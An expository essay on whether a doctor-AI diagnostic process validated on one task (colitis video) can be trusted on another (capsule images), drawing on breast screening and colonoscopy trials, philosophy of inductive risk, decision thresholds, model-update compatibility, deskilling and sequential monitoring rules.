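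Radiologists corrected the AI less often. They recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This forecast from old data assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as they did before, although a much larger share of those examinations would then show cancer.

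Endoscopists have also had mostly good results when AI helps them find polyps. Sánchez reports two randomised trials that measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma. With AI, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. Adding the first trial's 14.4-point gain to the second trial's starting rate would have forecast 34.7%, nearly six points too high. Multiplying by the first trial's ratio would have forecast 27.5%, less than two points too low. The ratio also works better for forecasting the first trial from the second. Two trials can't establish a rule, but they give the clinic a reason to forecast its gain both as a difference and as a ratio, and to compare the results.

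### Forecasts from the AI alone

Interval cancers allow a direct comparison between a forecast based on what the AI would have caught by itself and the result of a trial of the AI and radiologists together. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 45% of the Norwegian screening examinations of women who later had an interval cancer. If radiologists had found all those cancers at screening, the interval cancer rate would have fallen by 45%.

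In MASAI the interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which excludes the full 45% reduction. The top score only means that two radiologists read the examination, and they may still see nothing wrong. A high score may also come from a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. To account for this, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who had later been diagnosed with interval cancer. Two radiologists then judged whether each cancer had been visible at the time and whether the AI had located it correctly. A forecast that counts only visible and correctly located cancers is more realistic, though it still assumes that a radiologist would agree with the AI.

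The Norwegian comparison shows that an upgrade can look better than it is. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The upgrade mainly improved the AI on cancers that radiologists could already find, so there is little reason to expect it to help them find many more.

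The gap can be wider in work that is less visual. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores, although the model alone scored far higher. Sánchez found no other randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis, so it is unknown how typical this result is. He also cites physicians who were still misled by a model's wrong advice after being trained in how AI works. General knowledge of AI may therefore not be enough to repeat good results with a different system or task.

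An AI's earlier accuracy can also fail to predict its later accuracy, even when it is measured without a doctor. Sánchez gives the example of a model that hospitals already used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent evaluation, the model had a 63% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. A supplier's published accuracy on capsule images could likewise be wrong for the clinic.

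### What the failed forecasts have in common

The least accurate forecasts counted the errors that the software could correct but not the ones it could cause. Brem and colleagues' calculation leaves out correct answers that the software's marks might turn into wrong ones, and so does the count of top-scoring interval cancers. In the colorectal study with 21 endoscopists, a forecast with the same omission would have been more than double the actual improvement.

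Freer and Ulissey observed real radiologists, but under a protocol that had them complete an unaided reading first. Their result might have held up better if US facilities had strictly followed that order. The clinic could lose its colitis gain in the same way if the capsule software displays its marks from the start.

The better forecasts came from joint tests in ordinary work with ordinary patients. MASAI and PRAIM found effects in the same direction, as did the two colonoscopy trials. This is encouraging for anyone planning to move an established process to another hospital, but it is less relevant to the clinic's move. The breast screening studies all involved the same task, finding breast cancer on a mammogram, and differed only in the readers, software, protocol or patients. Those differences were enough to turn an increase of about a fifth into none. The clinic is also changing the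 organ, the camera and the question, so it would need a good reason to expect its gain to vary less than the gains in mammography did.

### Which results become known

These histories are not a random sample of what happens when people reuse a human-AI process. Researchers studied computer-aided detection at length because it cost over $400 million a year in the United States and many doctors doubted it. Disappointing results for a widely used tool attract attention, and other authors cite them for years. A hospital that successfully moves a process to a new department may never write up the result.

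Suppose 100 hospitals move a process to a new task, and the gain disappears in 20 of them. If researchers publish 60% of the failures and 20% of the successes, the literature will contain 12 failures and 16 successes. A reader would conclude that gains disappear 43% of the time, more than twice the true rate. Reviews can add to the problem; Sánchez says that he alone chose his sources, for their relevance, and that his review makes no claim about how complete the evidence is.

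Selection also affects the early results, favouring successes. Suppose many teams test tools that each truly raise accuracy by 2 points, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. If journals publish only the statistically significant gains, the published gains will average about 5 points. When other teams repeat the tests and publish everything, they will find an average of 2. The gains will seem to have shrunk in the new settings, although nothing about the tools or their users has changed. This may explain some of the drop from the early mammography trials to routine use, making transfer look worse than it is.

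The clinic can ask the AI's supplier for a list of every site that has used the system on capsule images, including those that stopped, and then ask the sites what they measured. Reading more published papers can't correct for either kind of selection. The clinic would learn more about its own prospects from the results of a complete list of even ten sites than from a larger number of published successes and failures, because the sites would be on the list whatever their results.

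## Setting the standard of proof by the cost of error

The clinic can never be certain that its doctors and AI will do as well on capsule images as they did on colitis, so it has to decide how sure it needs to be. Patients could get wrong answers if the clinic trusts a record that doesn't carry over to the new task, or miss out on better or faster answers if it rejects a record that does. Demanding more evidence makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, so the right amount of evidence depends on how bad each mistake would be.

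### Inductive risk

Philosophers once hoped to keep such judgements out of science. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they distinguished between arriving at a hypothesis and justifying it, and tried to make the justification depend only on reason and evidence.

Richard Rudner argued against this hope in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand far more evidence about the drug. Using a conventional significance level doesn't avoid this judgement, because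 a scientist who adopts the 5% level has decided how often to risk being wrong.

Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". He held that values are never evidence for or against a hypothesis, but that writing an adequate rule for accepting one requires deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The clinic's wish to start reading capsule images does not make its doctors and AI more accurate, but the harm of a missed lesion is a reason to demand better evidence of their accuracy.

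Hempel considered only the final step of accepting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, and that they should weigh the consequences of error at each step. She distinguishes this indirect role for values from a direct one, in which a value is itself the reason for a choice, as when a researcher rejects an experiment because it would harm people. The distinction, which is central to her 2009 book, separates caution from wishful thinking, since a pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants to is using values directly where only evidence should count.

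### The threshold for relying on the record

The argument can be turned into a calculation. Let p be the probability that the colitis result carries over, B the benefit of relying on it if it does, and C the loss if it doesn't. Refusing counts as zero. The expected value of relying is then pB − (1 − p)C, which is above zero when pB is larger than (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C/(B + C)

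If B is 10 and C is 90, the clinic should rely on the record only if p exceeds 90%. If p is 80%, relying on it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the clinic does better not to rely on it, even though the result would probably carry over. For belt buckles, C might be only 2, and the threshold would fall to about 17%.

The clinic can use this rule without putting a price on a missed lesion because, as Jeffrey (1956) notes of such calculations in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, only the ratios between the values matter. The doctors have to say how many times worse misplaced trust would be than needless refusal, measuring both against what patients would get otherwise. B is larger if refusal means waiting several months for a specialist than if a specialist can read the images tomorrow.

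### Testing first

The clinic can also test the process locally before deciding. Suppose a perfect test costs 2 and the process has an 80% chance of passing. If it passes, the clinic uses it and gains 10. Otherwise, the clinic refuses it and loses only the cost of the test. Testing first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, compared with −10 for relying on the process at once and 0 for refusing it. A perfect test would be worth running at any cost below 8. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes the limiting case in which every test costs more than the error it could prevent, so testing is never rational.

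Real tests sometimes fail a good process or pass a poor one. If s is the chance that the process passes when the result carries over, and f the chance that it passes when the result does not, testing first yields:

p × s × B − (1 − p) × f × C − cost of the test

Suppose the pair's error rate on capsule images is 5% if the result carries over and 15% if it doesn't. The clinic uses the 60-case test described earlier, which allows at most four errors. The pair would pass 82% of the time at the lower error rate and 4.2% at the higher one. Testing first yields 6.6 − 0.8 − 2 = 3.8, which is less than a perfect test would yield but more than refusing would.

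A poor test can be worse than no test. If the test passed 90% of good processes and 30% of bad ones, it would yield 7.2 − 5.4 − 2 = −0.2. If it passed half of the bad ones, a pass would raise the probability that the process is good only from 80% to 88%, which is below the threshold. No result could justify relying on the record, so the money the clinic spent on the test would be wasted.

The costs also determine how many errors the test should allow. In this table, B is still 10, p is 80%, and the test has 60 cases and costs 2.

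| Loss if the result does not carry over (C) | Threshold | Relying at once | Best limit on errors | Testing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | +6 | 6 | +5.4 |
| 90 | 90% | −10 | 4 | +3.8 |
| 900 | 98.9% | −172 | 2 | +0.6 |

The clinic should start without a test if errors would have minor consequences. If the consequences would be very serious, it should allow only two errors in the test, although a human-AI pair with a 5% error rate would then fail more often than it passed.

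People who disagree about p may still agree on what to do. With C at 90 and a limit of four errors, testing first is the best of the three options for any p between about 50% and 95%, so an optimistic doctor and a sceptical one can both support the test.

If they can't agree on any probability, they could follow the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad. Under this rule the clinic would always refuse, however likely the result is to carry over, because refusing never loses anything. Jeffrey calls the rule an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general policy, but accepts that such caution is sometimes wise.

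Jeffrey also compares decisions like this to skating on a frozen lake, since a skater can't arrange to fall in only partway if the ice breaks. But the clinic can rely on the pair for some images and send the rest elsewhere. Campagner and colleagues' counts for the small-bowel study give the pair an error rate of 13.2% when the professional and the AI initially agreed, 44% when they disagreed, and about 20% overall. Sending every disagreement to a specialist would have left the pair with 79% of the readings and an error rate about a third lower.

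*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) discusses methods for setting such a rule. They limit the error rate among accepted cases with a stated level of confidence, and accept as many cases as that limit allows. The paper adds a requirement that the process accept a minimum share of cases, because otherwise the clinic could meet any error limit by sending nearly every case to the specialist. The clinic has to choose both the minimum share and the error limit before applying these methods, since both depend on B and C.

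### Value judgements before the decision

The probability in these calculations already depends on value judgements, starting with the choice of loss. Suppose protocol A leads to 2 missed lesions and 10 false alarms in a batch of images, and protocol B leads to 6 missed lesions and 2 false alarms. B has the lower loss (8 against 12) if all errors count equally, but A has the lower loss (20 against 32) if a missed lesion counts as much as five false alarms.

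The clinic makes a similar choice when it decides what counts as the same task. If it defines the task broadly, as reading endoscopic images with AI advice, it can count the colitis record as evidence but risks misplaced trust. A narrower definition excludes that record and risks needlessly rejecting the process. Likewise, the more heavily the clinic discounts old cases, the less it risks misplaced trust and the more it risks needless rejection. The evidence rarely settles either choice completely, so the committee should consider which mistake it would rather risk.

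Labels can depend on value judgements too, even though they look like plain facts. Douglas's example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978 and regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times. At the middle dose, they found tumours in 20 of 50 rats in 1978, 27 in a 1980 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and 9 in a 1990 review for the paper industry. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

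If a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, dioxin looks safer, and the public bears the risk if she is wrong. If she calls them all cancerous, companies may have to pay for needless regulation. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would reduce bias, but it would not have fully worked here because the higher doses also visibly damaged the liver.

Doubtful capsule images could decide whether the pair passes the clinic's local test in the same way. Suppose the pair is clearly wrong on 3 of the 60 images and labels as normal another 3 that the labelling expert can't classify. The pair passes with three errors if the expert labels the doubtful images as normal, but fails with six if she labels them as lesions. The clinic should choose a rule for doubtful images before the test and report the result under both labels.

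### Should the assessor only report a probability?

Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor vaccinating children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet vaccinating pet monkeys does. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the batch, it will serve one of them badly. It should instead report the probability that the batch is safe and let each of them decide.

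The objection is serious for human-AI processes because several clinics may use one assessor's report. At a probability of 80%, a clinic with B = 10 and C = 90 should not rely on the record, because its threshold is 90%, but a clinic with B = 10 and C = 20 should, because its threshold is 67%. An assessor who declared the process "reliable enough" would mislead the first clinic.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that reporting a probability of 80% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his proposal did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks present laws without probabilities.

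Douglas's argument is more damaging to Jeffrey's position. The assessor's figure of 80% depends on how she labelled doubtful images and discounted old cases, and a clinic that sees only the figure can't undo those choices and may not know she made them.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) answers that scientists can avoid such choices by stating their uncertainty carefully, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The assessor could report a range instead of picking a single discount. From the earlier calculation, she could say that the pair's estimated accuracy on capsule images is between 80% and 86% if accuracy typically differs between such tasks by 3 to 10 points. Betz holds that enough hedging can make a claim as certain as the statement that Africa is larger than Australia, so that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error before accepting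 it.

*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes Betz's example and argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion, partly by examining the form in which advisers must communicate. For example, if a regulator's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, an assessor with a probability of 80% has to choose one of them, and the choice can affect whether the regulator approves the process. Hedging also makes a report less useful. A clinic that requires 85% accuracy can't tell from a range of 80% to 86% whether the process qualifies, and someone has to judge when a narrower claim is worth the greater risk of error.

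The same problem arises with test scores in machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's and Douglas's arguments to a competition to predict people's life outcomes, in which the models' scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may give up on predictions that would have made their policies more effective, while the opposite error, wrongly concluding that life outcomes are highly predictable, could lead governments to waste public money and harm the people they meant to help. Interpreting the scores therefore carried a risk for other people, even though nobody in the competition was making a policy decision.

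These replies show that an assessor can't keep values out of her report entirely, but they don't entitle her to impose her own. *Inductive Risk* notes that some philosophers think science must be value-free to be politically legitimate, and a patient may fairly ask why an assessor's view of how bad a missed lesion is should count for more than the patient's. *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* proposes that advisers state social goals as separate premises. The clinic's assessor could write that the evidence is sufficient if misplaced trust is only twice as bad as needless refusal, but too weak if it is nine times as bad. She should also list her choices about labels, tasks and discounts, and show how the answer changes if those choices change. The institution then chooses the premise and has to defend it.

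### Whose costs count

So far B and C have combined everyone's benefits and losses, but the people who gain from the process are often not the people its errors harm. Suppose the clinic gets most of the benefit, through saved time, while patients bear most of the loss.

| | Clinic | Patients | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the result carries over | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Loss if it does not | 10 | 80 | 90 |
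| Probability needed | 56% | 98% | 90% |
| Relying at once, at 80% | +4.4 | −14.4 | −10 |
| Perfect test first, at the clinic's expense | +4.4 | +1.6 | +6 |

At a probability of 80%, a clinic that looked only at its own column would go ahead and would have no reason to run the test, which costs it exactly as much as it saves. Patients, who don't make the decision, would gain 16 from the test on average. This is a reason for a regulator to require local tests, or for a hospital to pay for them from a budget that the department can't spend on anything else.

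Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't fully solve the problem. If the probability rises to 95%, relying at once yields +5 overall, but the clinic gains 7.1 while the patients lose 2.1. Someone who cares only about the total would approve, but someone who thinks the clinic should not gain by making patients worse off would object. Better statistics would not settle this dispute, but the clinic could avoid it by sharing some of its gain with patients, for instance by using the saved time to see them sooner.

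Unlike a patient, who can ask for another reading, an applicant for public benefits usually can't go to another office. If a caseworker and an AI wrongly reject her, she loses income, while the office saves money and may never learn of the error. The office's own experience will therefore tend to understate C. Different errors also hurt different parties in Douglas's dioxin case, where lax regulation harms public health and strict regulation costs industry money. Schmidt and Blatt suggest that the standard for a reliable process may need to distinguish wrong positive answers from wrong negative ones and account for error rates in different social groups. For the benefits office, that would mean a separate limit on wrongful rejections.

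### The cost of working together

The net gain described earlier, gain − λc, weights the cost of working together, c, by a rate λ that the institution sets. Ferrario and colleagues describe three ways to set that rate. An institution can adopt a simple rule, such as allowing an extra minute of review only if it prevents at least a certain amount of loss. It can borrow a figure from a related field, such as the amount health economists consider worth paying for a given improvement in health. Or it can consult experts, oversight bodies and the people affected, and document its reasons.

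Suppose a hospital values an avoided misreading at £300 and a doctor's minute at £3. An extra minute is then worthwhile if it prevents at least a hundredth of an error, so λ is 0.01. If joint reading takes two extra minutes per colitis video, a gain of 0.03 becomes a net gain of 0.01. Even if the full gain carried over to capsule recordings, five extra minutes per recording would make the net gain −0.02, and joint reading would not be worthwhile.

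Ferrario and colleagues expect high-risk institutions such as hospitals to set a higher λ, because interaction is expensive there. But higher stakes alone would lower λ. If avoiding a misreading were worth £1,000, λ would fall to 0.003 and the five minutes would be worthwhile. Only a shortage of doctors' time is a reason to raise λ, and a hospital should say whether its figure reflects the stakes or the shortage.

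The formula also doesn't count the time saved by a pair that only matches its better member's performance, because Ferrario and colleagues define net gain only where the pair performs better than that member. A clinic with a long waiting list might value the time saved highly.

### Good enough, and for whom

A pair with a positive net gain may still not be good enough, because the clinic has alternatives besides the doctors alone and the AI alone. Suppose the doctors miss 30% of lesions on capsule images, the AI 25% and the pair 20%, while a specialist centre misses 8%. The pair has a gain of five percentage points on lesions over the AI alone, but patients who can reach the centre would be safer there. If they can't, 20% may be the best result available, and the clinic has to decide whether offering capsule examinations with that miss rate is better than offering none.

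The pair can also do better on average while doing worse for one group of patients. In this invented example, a tenth of the clinic's 1,000 patients have had bowel surgery, which changes how their images look.

| | Doctors' errors | AI's errors | Pair's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients without surgery | 108 | 126 | 81 |
| 100 patients with surgery | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 146 | 99 |

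Overall, the pair makes 21 fewer errors than the doctors alone, but it makes six more among the patients who have had surgery. Because the clinic knows who has had surgery, it can have the doctors read those patients' images without the AI. The total then falls from 99 errors to 93, and neither group is worse off than with the doctors alone.

It is hard to tell whether the harm to the smaller group is real. Suppose that among the 100 patients, the pair was wrong and the doctor right in 10 cases, and the reverse was true in 4. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so by the usual standard the clinic has not shown that the pair does worse. If it keeps using the pair until it has proof, these patients bear the risk in the meantime, and proof takes longer to gather for a smaller group. The clinic could instead weigh the cost of error separately for this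 group. It loses little by reading a tenth of the images without the AI if the apparent harm was only chance, while continuing with the pair could mean six more wrong answers for every 100 such patients. The clinic therefore needs much weaker evidence to withdraw the AI from this group than to introduce it.

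## Rechecking when the AI, the people or the cases change

Suppose the pair passes the local test and the clinic starts using it on capsule images. The test covered one version of the AI, one group of doctors and the patients seen over a few months. All three will change, and each change makes the test result a weaker guide to the next case.

The AI may change fastest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the top place on its index of AI capability had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. A clinic that labels 20 cases a week needs 48 weeks to collect the 960 cases needed to distinguish a two-point gain from zero. At that pace, the top place would change six or seven times in those 48 weeks. The clinic's software doesn't change every time a new model takes the top place, but a team that always moves to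 the newest model may never have a usable record.

### When an update moves the AI's errors

An update that makes the AI more accurate can still make the doctors who use it less accurate, because its new errors may fall on cases where they have learned to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed this with a game in which online workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Accepting the AI's answer earned workers 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, while working out the answer themselves earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as failing on every blue square.

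After 75 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the update only removed errors, workers earned more than those whose AI had stayed at 80%. If it also introduced new ones, they earned less, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

A worker who keeps following the old pattern can lose most of her earnings. If she has learned that pattern perfectly, she accepts the AI's answer on the 80% of objects where it is right, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose all the new errors, 15% of objects, fall among those she accepts. If she carries on as before, she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. Someone who knew nothing about the AI and accepted every answer would earn 1 cent. Doctors may lose less, since they can sometimes see that a grade is wrong, whereas the workers could learn only about the AI.

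Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They took models that predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, and retrained them on 25 times as much data. The models improved, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The old versions had learned from just 200 examples, so an update to a mature product may get fewer of the old version's correct answers wrong.

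Newer tests have found the same problem in large language models, though without a human partner. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries. With different instructions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. The effect of an update can therefore depend on the protocol around the model, so a supplier's test under another protocol may not predict the effect at the clinic.

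It is also hard to tell from the AI's output which answers an update has made wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. For example, one model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differed more often added useful information. No sign worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely helped.

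The clinic can check more directly because it kept its labelled cases. It can run the new version on all of them before any doctor sees it. Suppose the old version was right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 850, including 720 of those 800. Compatibility is then 720/800, or 0.90, and 80 of the new version's 150 errors are on cases where doctors could previously rely on the AI. This check takes little work, but it will make the new version look better than it is if the supplier trained it on the same cases.

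Doctors should then see those 80 cases, not just a notice that the software has changed, because people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct a simple game-playing agent and then judge whether the updated agent was better. Showing the old and new agents side by side, in a situation where their scores differed most, helped people notice when an update had made the agent worse.

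Measuring the doctors' unaided accuracy won't reveal a bad update either. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, re-analysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves before and after seeing an AI's advice. For one group, the advice's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. The share of the group's final choices that were good dropped from 69.6% in the ten trials before the fall to 20.8% in the next five, and recovered only to 32.8% in the five after that. Their unaided first choices showed no comparable decline. Few updates are that bad, but the clinic has to track the accuracy of the joint answer to catch one.

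### When the AI overtakes the doctors

A successful update can also eliminate the gain, as the earlier forecast for the 21 endoscopists shows when extended to smaller and larger updates. The forecast assumes that the endoscopists keep responding to right and wrong advice as they did before. Without the AI, they err in 23.1% of readings.

| Share of the tool's errors removed | Tool alone errs | Pair errs | Gain in percentage points |
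|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 19.8% | +3.4 |
| 15% | 23.0% | 17.9% | +5.1 |
| 50% | 13.5% | 13.6% | 0.0 |
| 75% | 6.8% | 10.5% | −3.7 |

The gain from pairing them grows until the tool is as accurate as the endoscopists, then shrinks and becomes a loss, even though the pair's error rate falls throughout. After the last update, patients would be better off with the tool alone. Endoscopists could avoid this dominance trap by overriding the tool less often. A clinic that monitors only joint accuracy would see steady improvement and would not recheck whether its protocol still makes sense.

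People often cite chess as a case where the human's contribution to a human-AI team shrank or disappeared as the AI improved. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, and engines have since become far stronger than any human. But teams in such tournaments chose their own engines and hardware, so the results don't show how much of a team's performance came from the human. They make it plausible that the human's contribution shrank, but don't establish when or whether it reached zero.

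### When the doctors change

The clearest warning about loss of skill is the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in adenoma detection without AI, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025. Sánchez reports that their study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies. With that many procedures, the 95% interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, without allowing for differences between endoscopists. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the study compared two periods without a control group. Patients or workloads may have changed, and the colonoscopies done without AI may have been unusual ones once AI was routine. Sánchez treats the result as a signal to investigate, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment on AI in bowel screening, also advises caution.

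A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
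| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, though. For the experienced group, the interval for the odds ratio (after AI versus before) runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. That is nearly as large as the fall Budzyń and colleagues reported, so the two studies are compatible.

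Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later independent colonoscopies. But they compared only six endoscopists and used existing routine records.

The clinic can't settle this question quickly with its own figures, because it would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before AI and 800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. It can still have doctors answer before seeing the AI's output, or schedule some work without the AI, so that a large loss would show up and the doctors would keep practising. The unaided figures also matter on days when the AI is out of service.

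Deference is easier to track. Each quarter, the clinic can calculate how often doctors keep their own answer when the AI disagrees. If that share falls from 60% to 30% in a year, the clinic has to check who was right in those disagreements, because the doctors may be right to defer more often if the AI has improved. If the AI hasn't changed and is right in the same share of disagreements as before, the doctors have probably stopped checking its answers.

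Experience with the task doesn't prevent this kind of error. Liu also re-analysed a study of 223 people with an average of 15.5 years in dermatology. On cases where the AI was wrong, 51% of their answers were right before they saw its advice and 44% afterwards. In a separate study of logic problems, a tutorial made people better judges of their own performance but no better at resisting wrong advice. So a clinic that retrains its doctors should test them on cases where the AI is wrong, not just ask how well they think they are doing.

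### When the cases change

Patients, cameras and referral habits change even when the AI and the doctors stay the same. Researchers call this drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without influencing care. The incoming data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold for flagging a mammogram had to be reset. In another British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set a separate threshold for each of two centres using 10,000 of that centre's cases, as it would before a real launch.

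Equipment is one cause of such differences. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies tested one AI at one site with one make of machine, so their results may not hold for another make. If the clinic buys a new capsule camera, it should likewise doubt that its old results still apply.

A good record can also cause drift. Suppose local doctors hear that the clinic's pair does well on colitis and begin to refer their most puzzling patients. With the invented accuracies used earlier, the pair's accuracy drops from 88.8% to 83.6% if the share of easy videos falls from 80% to 60%. By tracking accuracy separately for easy and hard videos, the clinic can tell whether the pair has become worse at reading them or is just seeing more hard ones. Even if only the mix has changed, patients still receive more wrong answers and may need a second reader.

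In the clinic, if the human-AI pair has done well, doctors may start using it for questions nobody has tested. A doctor who trusts it on inflamed lesions might begin relying on it to rule out bleeding. The log should record the question asked, because the image alone won't show that the task has changed.

### A rule for sounding the alarm

A monitoring rule needs an error rate the clinic accepts and one it must not miss. Suppose these are 10% and 15%. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

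- each wrong joint answer adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405
- each right one subtracts 0.057, since ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057

The score measures how much better an error rate of 15% fits the results than one of 10%. If the clinic allows a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. At −2.94, the clinic concludes that the rate is still 10% and resets the score to zero. With 18 errors in 100 cases, the score is 2.6. One more error raises it to 3.0 and sets off the alarm.

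If the true error rate is 15%, the test reaches a decision after about 217 cases on average, or 11 weeks at 20 cases a week. Over those 217 cases, the pair gives about 11 more wrong answers than the clinic had accepted. The test would detect a larger deterioration sooner. If the true error rate is 10%, the test takes about 243 cases on average to reach a decision.

The test is slower if the pair deteriorates partway through a run. After 100 cases at a 10% error rate, the score is about −1.1, so it has further to rise before it triggers an alarm. In a common variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum), the score never falls below zero. With the same alarm level, this variant takes at most about 180 cases on average to detect a rate of 15%, but it gives a false alarm about once every 1,800 cases. The clinic can raise the alarm level if that is too often. It will also need a higher level if it keeps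 separate scores for several patient groups, since each score adds false alarms.

The clinic should decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm, such as by having a second doctor read every case until someone finds the cause. Otherwise, staff will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

The rule depends on knowing the right answers, which often arrive late. If each label takes eight weeks and the clinic reads 20 cases a week, the clinic will read another 160 cases before it learns the result of the first. An alarm that needs 217 labelled cases then comes after about 377 readings. In breast screening, it can take two years to learn that the radiologists missed a cancer, and by then the software may be out of date.

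Late labels can also make recent results look too good. Tissue samples quickly confirm the lesions that the pair reported, while the ones it missed are discovered later, when patients return with symptoms. The clinic should therefore group cases by the date of reading and score each batch only once nearly all its labels are in. If it can establish the truth for only a random tenth of its cases, the average of 217 labelled cases will take 2,170 readings to reach.

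Some warning signs need no labels:

- how often the AI flags a lesion
- how often the doctors and the AI disagree
- how often the doctors change their answer
- the mix of patients, cameras and referring doctors

If the AI flagged 8% of images last month and 12% this month, something has changed, perhaps a camera setting or the actual rate of disease. The increase is a reason to label more cases right away, but it can't by itself show that the human-AI pair has become less accurate.

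### Extending use in stages

The clinic can limit the harm from an undetected problem by starting small. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further use a period without accidents justifies, using autonomous vehicles as their example. Suppose an assessor is 92% confident from the start that a vehicle has no design fault that could cause an accident, and wants 95% confidence that no accident will occur. A period of driving without accidents then justifies about five times as much further driving.

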